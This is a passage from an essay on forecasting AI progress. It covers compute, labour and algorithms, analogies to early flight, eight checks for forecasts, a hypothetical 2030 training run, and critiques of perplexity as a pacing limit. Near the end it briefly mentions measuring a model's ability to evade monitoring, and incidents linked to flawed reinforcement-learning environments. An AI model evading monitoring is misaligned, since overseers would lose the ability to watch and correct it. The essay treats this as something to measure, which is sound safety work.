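where *a* and *b* say how much an order of magnitude of each is worth. Training compute has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, which is 0.64 orders of magnitude. For labour, take the 1.6-fold growth in OpenAI's staff that Whitfill and colleagues used, which is 0.20 orders of magnitude and probably faster than the field as a whole. Labour then contributes as much as compute only if *b* is more than three times *a*.

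Counting its effect on algorithms could nearly double compute's contribution. At the rates Alexander measured, physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year while algorithms improved threefold. If experiments caused all of that improvement, every tenfold increase in compute would have brought a further sevenfold gain from better algorithms. There would have been no further gain if researchers' ideas caused all of it. Both inputs rose throughout the period, so we can't tell from the trends alone which case is closer to the truth.

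The formula's weak point is that it adds the two inputs, which assumes that plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. Suppose instead that each researcher can use only a certain amount of compute productively. Then progress grows only 1.6-fold a year, in line with hiring, and most of the extra chips add nothing. The faster growth of compute therefore supports Shulman's conclusion only together with some version of the production function that Hanson asked Moravec for.

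### What deep learning adds

The history of deep learning suggests that compute has contributed substantially to progress. AlexNet, the image classifier that drew many researchers to neural networks in 2012, used a type of design from the 1980s. Its developers trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards. Since then, developers have kept getting better models by training with more compute. Grok 4 was trained with more than a thousand times as much compute as GPT-3.

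Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, which is good evidence for the second half of Shulman's argument. Someone who had invented the Transformer in 1995 would have had little reason to prefer it. More compute made the invention valuable and probably made it easier to recognise.

Still, somebody had to invent it, and deep learning had to wait for data as well as compute. AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled by hand, a collection that didn't exist in the 1990s. Language models were trained on text that millions of people had put online for other reasons. Forecasters could leave data out of their calculations because so much of it was already there, but they can't assume that records of people doing year-long projects are as plentiful.

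The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model with human researchers implies that compute drives roughly nine-tenths of the growth in time horizons and hiring drives the rest. But their formula allows more of one input to make up for less of the other, and they estimated its parameters from a period when no company could multiply its research staff very quickly.

AI that does research changes this. If Davidson interprets the recent speed-up at Anthropic correctly, labour limited progress more than the older data suggested.

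AI systems that do research also weaken the first half of Shulman's argument, because research labour may no longer be the slow-growing input. Compute could still become more important, because these systems run on chips that a company could also use for training or experiments. But a forecaster who counts chips would also need to know how much useful research each one provides, which depends on how capable the models already are.

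### When one input can stand for the rest

Flight and deep learning suggest four conditions for a useful forecast from one input:

- More of the input keeps improving the result over the whole range that the forecast covers.
- The other necessary inputs are already available, will arrive sooner, or are things that the input can buy.
- The forecaster knows the requirement, and how fast better methods are lowering it, closely enough that the remaining error is worth only a few years of growth.
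- The question is broad enough. A decade may be within reach when a year or the name of the winner isn't.

Compute has met the first condition well so far. Adding more of it has improved neural networks over many orders of magnitude, although nobody has shown that this will continue all the way to AI that can do everything a person can. The supply of data and researchers has mostly kept up too, partly because success attracted money to pay for them. Engine power, by contrast, could not give the Wrights a control system, and they were not waiting for the engine.

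Estimating how much of the resource is needed is the hardest part, even for flight. In 1891 Langley reported that one horsepower could carry over 90 kilograms of flat surface through the air at about 40 miles an hour. The Flyer and its pilot weighed about 340 kilograms, or 28 kilograms per horsepower. Applying Langley's figure to a whole aircraft would therefore have underestimated the power needed by a factor of about three. That error was tolerable because improvements in engines could make up the difference within several years.

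Bird muscle was a reasonable anchor because birds and aeroplanes both have to hold a weight up in moving air, and the same formula gives the power this takes. An engineer in 1900 could have measured a wing, put the numbers into the formula and checked whether the comparison with birds was about right. Nobody has a formula like that for the operations a mind needs, so an estimate based on the brain can't be checked in the same way.

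## What the cases share, and how to check for a missing mechanism

Without a formula like the aeroplane designers', AI forecasters measured a resource carefully and then had to assume how much ability it would bring.

| Forecast | Resource | Conversion step | Left out | Error, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Operations per second at a given price | A computer as fast as a brain will soon be as capable | Training, and buyers willing to pay far more | One omission made his date too early, the other too late |
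| Kurzweil | Operations per second for $1,000 | Brain scans will supply the software | Progress once AIs do the research | Hardware date about six years too early |
| Evolution's total | Computation by all past nervous systems | Engineers will need about as much as natural selection did | Human design, but also environments and luck | Requirement probably far too high |
| Krauss; Stiefel and Coggan | Energy | A machine must do as much computation as the brain | Methods that need fewer operations | Requirement probably far too high |
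| Biological Anchors | Training compute | A large enough training run will produce transformative AI | Most of the ways compute became more useful | Median about 20 years too late, by Alexander's estimate |
| *AI 2027* | Length of tasks | An AI that passes long tests can do a researcher's coding | The gap between tests and jobs | Looked too early in 2025, undecided now |
| Early aeroplanes | Engine power for its weight | An engine that matches bird muscle is enough | Control, wings and propellers | Right decade, no use for the year |

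Some of these errors were in the estimate of how much computation AI requires. The computation done by every past nervous system and the computation in a detailed simulation of brain cells are both huge, but an engineer needs to reproduce neither. Cotra's main error was in a growth rate. She greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, though her forecast for the largest training run of 2025 was almost exactly right.

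Kurzweil's later dates have a different fault, because he extended a trend produced by human researchers into decades when he expected machines to do the research. The accelerating curve behind *AI 2027* depended on a 10 per cent figure that its forecasters' reasons didn't support. Both forecasts relied on the shape of a curve in place of a causal explanation.

A wrong requirement shifts the forecast date by a fixed number of years, while the error from a wrong growth rate increases with the length of the forecast. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the forecaster assumes 1.3-fold, after a little over eight years the error is as large as that from a requirement set a thousand times too high. A forecaster who has treated a trend as its own cause can't detect the mistake from past data, because the line fits well until the real cause changes.

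### Eight checks

A forecast can get the date roughly right even when it leaves out the mechanism, as the engine forecast would have done, so waiting for the outcome is a slow and unreliable way to test the reasoning. These questions test the reasoning in advance.

1. What else does the ability depend on? Write the conversion step as a function of every input, such as ability = F(compute, methods, data, research labour). A forecast from compute alone works only if each of the others stays constant, keeps growing alongside compute as before, or hardly matters. It is a bad sign if the forecaster can't say which, as when Hanson asked Moravec for a production function. Whitfill and colleagues did write down a function for time horizons, so readers can see that AI labour isn't in it. Their function also gives a figure that others can check: it implies that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year,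 close to the threefold that Ho and colleagues had measured.

2. Would the argument work as well for another resource that the system uses? If it would, and gives an absurd date, the forecaster needs a reason to prefer the original resource. The brain's 20 watts would have put AGI in 1945.

3. What would a thousand times more of this resource achieve if nothing else changed? In a bad case, most of it would sit idle, as faster computers would for anyone simulating a roundworm without knowing how its cells respond. For AI models, researchers can partly measure the answer. Epoch AI combines the scores on its Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks, with data on training compute to separate the gains due to compute from those due to better software.

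4. What date would the method have given in an earlier year, with that year's data? It may already have passed, as it had for anyone who expected human-level AI from Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain. It may also always be the same distance away.

5. Which input did the forecaster study least, and how far does the date move when it changes? The worst answer is that it moves the date more than the inputs that got most of the attention, as algorithmic progress did for Cotra.

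6. Can the forecaster already predict which way new knowledge will push the estimate? If so, the estimate should move now. Suppose someone sees an 80 per cent chance that better methods will cut a requirement a hundredfold and a 20 per cent chance of no change. Their best guess should fall today by 0.8 × 2, or 1.6 orders of magnitude. The 10^43 operations for evolution failed this check, because almost any insight into how minds work would have lowered the requirement.

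7. What produces the trend, and will it still do so at the forecast date? "It has held for decades" is a bad answer. The best score on the Capabilities Index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI, roughly since developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A line fitted to the earlier scores gave no hint of this.

8. What could prove the forecast wrong within a year or two? If nothing could, nobody will find the error in time to use it. The AI Futures Project did better. Its model gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the speed-up that METR reported three months later, so its forecasters learned quickly that something was wrong.

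### A training run in 2030

A hypothetical forecaster in December 2026 starts from the largest known training run, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run reaches 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP in late 2030. That is 5,000 times as much as Grok 4, which used about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. The jump from GPT-3 to Grok 4 took AI from writing plausible paragraphs to doing programming jobs that take a person an hour or more. The forecaster concludes that a second, larger jump will bring human-level AI in 2030.

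The projection of compute is the stronger half of this argument, but it depends on spending. Cotra expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. If that improves 1.49-fold a year, the 2030 run costs about $750 billion, more than twice her limit of 1 per cent of American GDP. Rising budgets produce much of the trend, and their growth could easily slow before 2030. OpenAI projects that its spending on compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In the extreme case, if budgets had stayed at Grok 4's level, better chips alone would not make the run affordable until late 2046.

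The projection also makes predictions that people can check now. It puts the largest run at 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in July 2026 and about 5 × 10^27 in December. In November, Epoch AI still knew of nothing larger than Grok 4, so the public record is already behind the forecast. A larger run may exist, because developers often keep the size of their runs secret.

The conversion from compute to ability is even less reliable. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some of these models advanced the frontier of ability. Grok 4 came out earlier and used over five times as much compute, so it would still be ahead of them if training compute determined ability. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says compute could still be the most important resource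 for AI research and development, which involves much more than one training run.

More compute alone would also leave the developer short of data. Under the Chinchilla recipe, the model and its training data should each grow with the square root of compute. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 16 trillion tokens, and the 2030 run has 66,000 times as much compute, so it would need about 250 times as much data, or about 4,000 trillion tokens. Without that much useful text, or a substitute for it, much of the extra compute would be wasted.

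The problem I'd least expect the forecaster to notice appears when we replace compute with another resource.

Anything that grows at a steady rate will grow by the same factor in the next five years as it did in the last five. Spending on training and OpenAI's number of employees both grow this way, so a chart of OpenAI's employees would also give a date of about 2030 for the next increase of the same factor. The date comes from assuming that the next five years will bring at least as much progress as the last five. That may be a reasonable guess, but the chart of compute is not evidence for it.

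In 2020 the same reasoning would have given 2025, and in 2030 it will give 2035. The predicted date stays five years away, similar to Platt's law, the observation that forecasts tend to put human-level AI about 30 years away.

The forecaster has also spent almost no effort on estimating the requirement, a second 5,000-fold jump. If the true figure is a hundred times larger or smaller, the date moves by 2.9 years. It is unclear whether the jump includes better methods, which improved a great deal between GPT-3 and Grok 4. If 5,000-fold is the jump needed with Grok 4's methods, and methods improve tenfold a year (Epoch AI's best guess), the forecast date is September 2027. Either way, new methods will tend to lower the number of operations needed, so a forecaster who expects them should not use 2.5 × 10^30 as a middle estimate.

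If budgets keep growing, the projection is still a fair estimate of how much compute a developer could use in 2030, but estimating when human-level AI will arrive requires a separate argument.

### Perplexity as a measure of AI

OpenAI has proposed using one quantity to decide when developers should slow down. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The measure of progress that Altman and Brockman suggest is perplexity, which they call OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

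Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = the average of −ln p over all the tokens

and perplexity is *e* to that power. Lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. AI researchers also call log-perplexity the "loss".

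In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had argued for this measure eight days earlier. He reasons that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly make use of that intelligence. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7.

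That last claim works like a requirement, which anyone can turn into a date by extending the trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one.

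Perplexity covers only pretraining and leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). This is the measure's main weakness, and it becomes clear when a model's ability is written as a function of all its inputs. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The next table gives the log-perplexity of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's index of ability. The figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post.

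| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

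Mowshowitz (2026) notices the same thing over a longer period in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, though they came out almost three years apart. At METR's seven-month doubling time, time horizons grew more than twentyfold between the two releases. Someone who watched only perplexity would have thought AI had nearly stopped improving.

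*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity doesn't always select the more accurate model, so it can mislead even as a measure of prediction. Suppose two models answer questions with two possible answers. The first always gives the right answer a probability of 49 per cent, so it always picks the wrong one, and its log-perplexity is 0.71. The second gives the right answer 90 per cent on seven questions out of ten and 1 per cent on the other three. It is right 70 per cent of the time, but its log-perplexity is worse, at 1.46, because confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

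Kaplan's other two objections concern what produces the trend and whether that will change. Developers have lowered loss because lower loss made their models better. Under a limit, they would have a reason to keep loss high. Kaplan thinks they could change training to make a model's loss look worse without reducing its ability, with almost no downside. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

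Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would not stop. Among open-weight reasoning models, ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as ability at the frontier, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75 per cent. If the result applies to the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, particularly if a cap made developers focus on other kinds of improvement.

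Perplexity still has some use despite this evidence. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's unreleased model of November 2026 has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is considerably more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Pachocki also proposed limits that combine loss with other measurements, so Kaplan's first objection is strongest against a limit on loss alone. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

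The scale doesn't show where human ability lies, so it can't by itself set a limit relative to people. Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't say where it should be. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Kaplan thinks only the slopes are worth comparing.

Forecasters have tried to place human abilities on the scale before. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains a method by Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu that uses log-perplexity to estimate how long a model's writing could pass for a person's. Liu combined this method with the past relation between loss and compute, and estimated that a GPT able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of world GDP. Less than three years later, AI was making major discoveries in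 mathematics for a tiny fraction of that. Liu's figure might still be right for a paper that nobody could distinguish from a person's, but AI did not need to write such a paper to do useful research. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores.

### How far to trust the checks

Every forecaster leaves something out, so anyone who applies these checks without a sense of proportion can reject any forecast. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the imaginary Moravec complains that "the future is hard to predict" is a "fully general counterargument", one that works against everything. Yudkowsky admits that it is, but when Moravec predicts that the Sun will rise in the east in 1992, Yudkowsky has to limit his claim to new and unfamiliar events.

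An omission doesn't justify rejecting a forecast if it moves the date by less than the forecaster's stated margin, so it helps to estimate how many years each omission adds or removes. A critic in 1900 could have used the checks to dismiss a forecast of flight based on engines, because it left out control and nobody had a reliable figure for the power needed. That forecast would still have been right to within about a decade. Cotra left out the length of training runs, which hardly affected her date, but her error about algorithms moved it by many years.

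People who expect AI to take a long time should answer the same questions. For example, someone who says progress will stop when developers run out of text is also forecasting from one resource. They need to explain why better methods or new kinds of data won't make up for the shortage.

The checks come from cases whose results are mostly known, so naturally they catch the errors in those cases. Cotra's forecast allows a slightly fairer test, because we can use only the evidence she had. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander says she did do a sensitivity analysis, at least in spirit. She discussed which inputs mattered most and gave readers tools for changing them, but her forecast still gave early dates too low a probability.

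The fastest rate in her evidence was a halving of the required computation every 13 months, or 1.9-fold a year. With Alexander's figures for the gap and for physical compute, that rate cuts the wait from 21.6 years to 16.5, and the rate he says actually occurred cuts it to 13.1. Testing the most extreme value available in 2020 would therefore have revealed about five of the 8.5 years that her estimate of algorithmic progress added to the wait. The check works only as far as the forecaster is willing to stretch the range, and a few studies of other kinds of program were a poor guide to how far to stretch it.

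A mechanism can also pass a test without being right. Whitfill and colleagues found nearly straight lines, which fit their theory, but they point out that other theories would predict the same pattern.

Rejecting a model is no reason to expect AI later. Alexander complains that many critics of Cotra's report went from "this could be wrong" to "so we needn't worry", which he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. Yudkowsky similarly says of Moravec's forecast that a completely broken argument for AI in 2010 doesn't mean AI won't arrive in 2010. Several forecasts in the first table, including Cotra's, had AI arriving too late or costing too much.

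Someone who rejects a model should rely on the rest of their evidence. Suppose someone in 2021 gave half their weight to Cotra's forecast, which put the chance of transformative AI by 2031 at 10 per cent, and half to other evidence that suggested 30 per cent. Their overall estimate would have been 20 per cent. If they then decided her method was worthless, their estimate should have risen to 30 per cent. If their other evidence had suggested 2 per cent, rejecting her method would have lowered their estimate from 6 per cent to 2.
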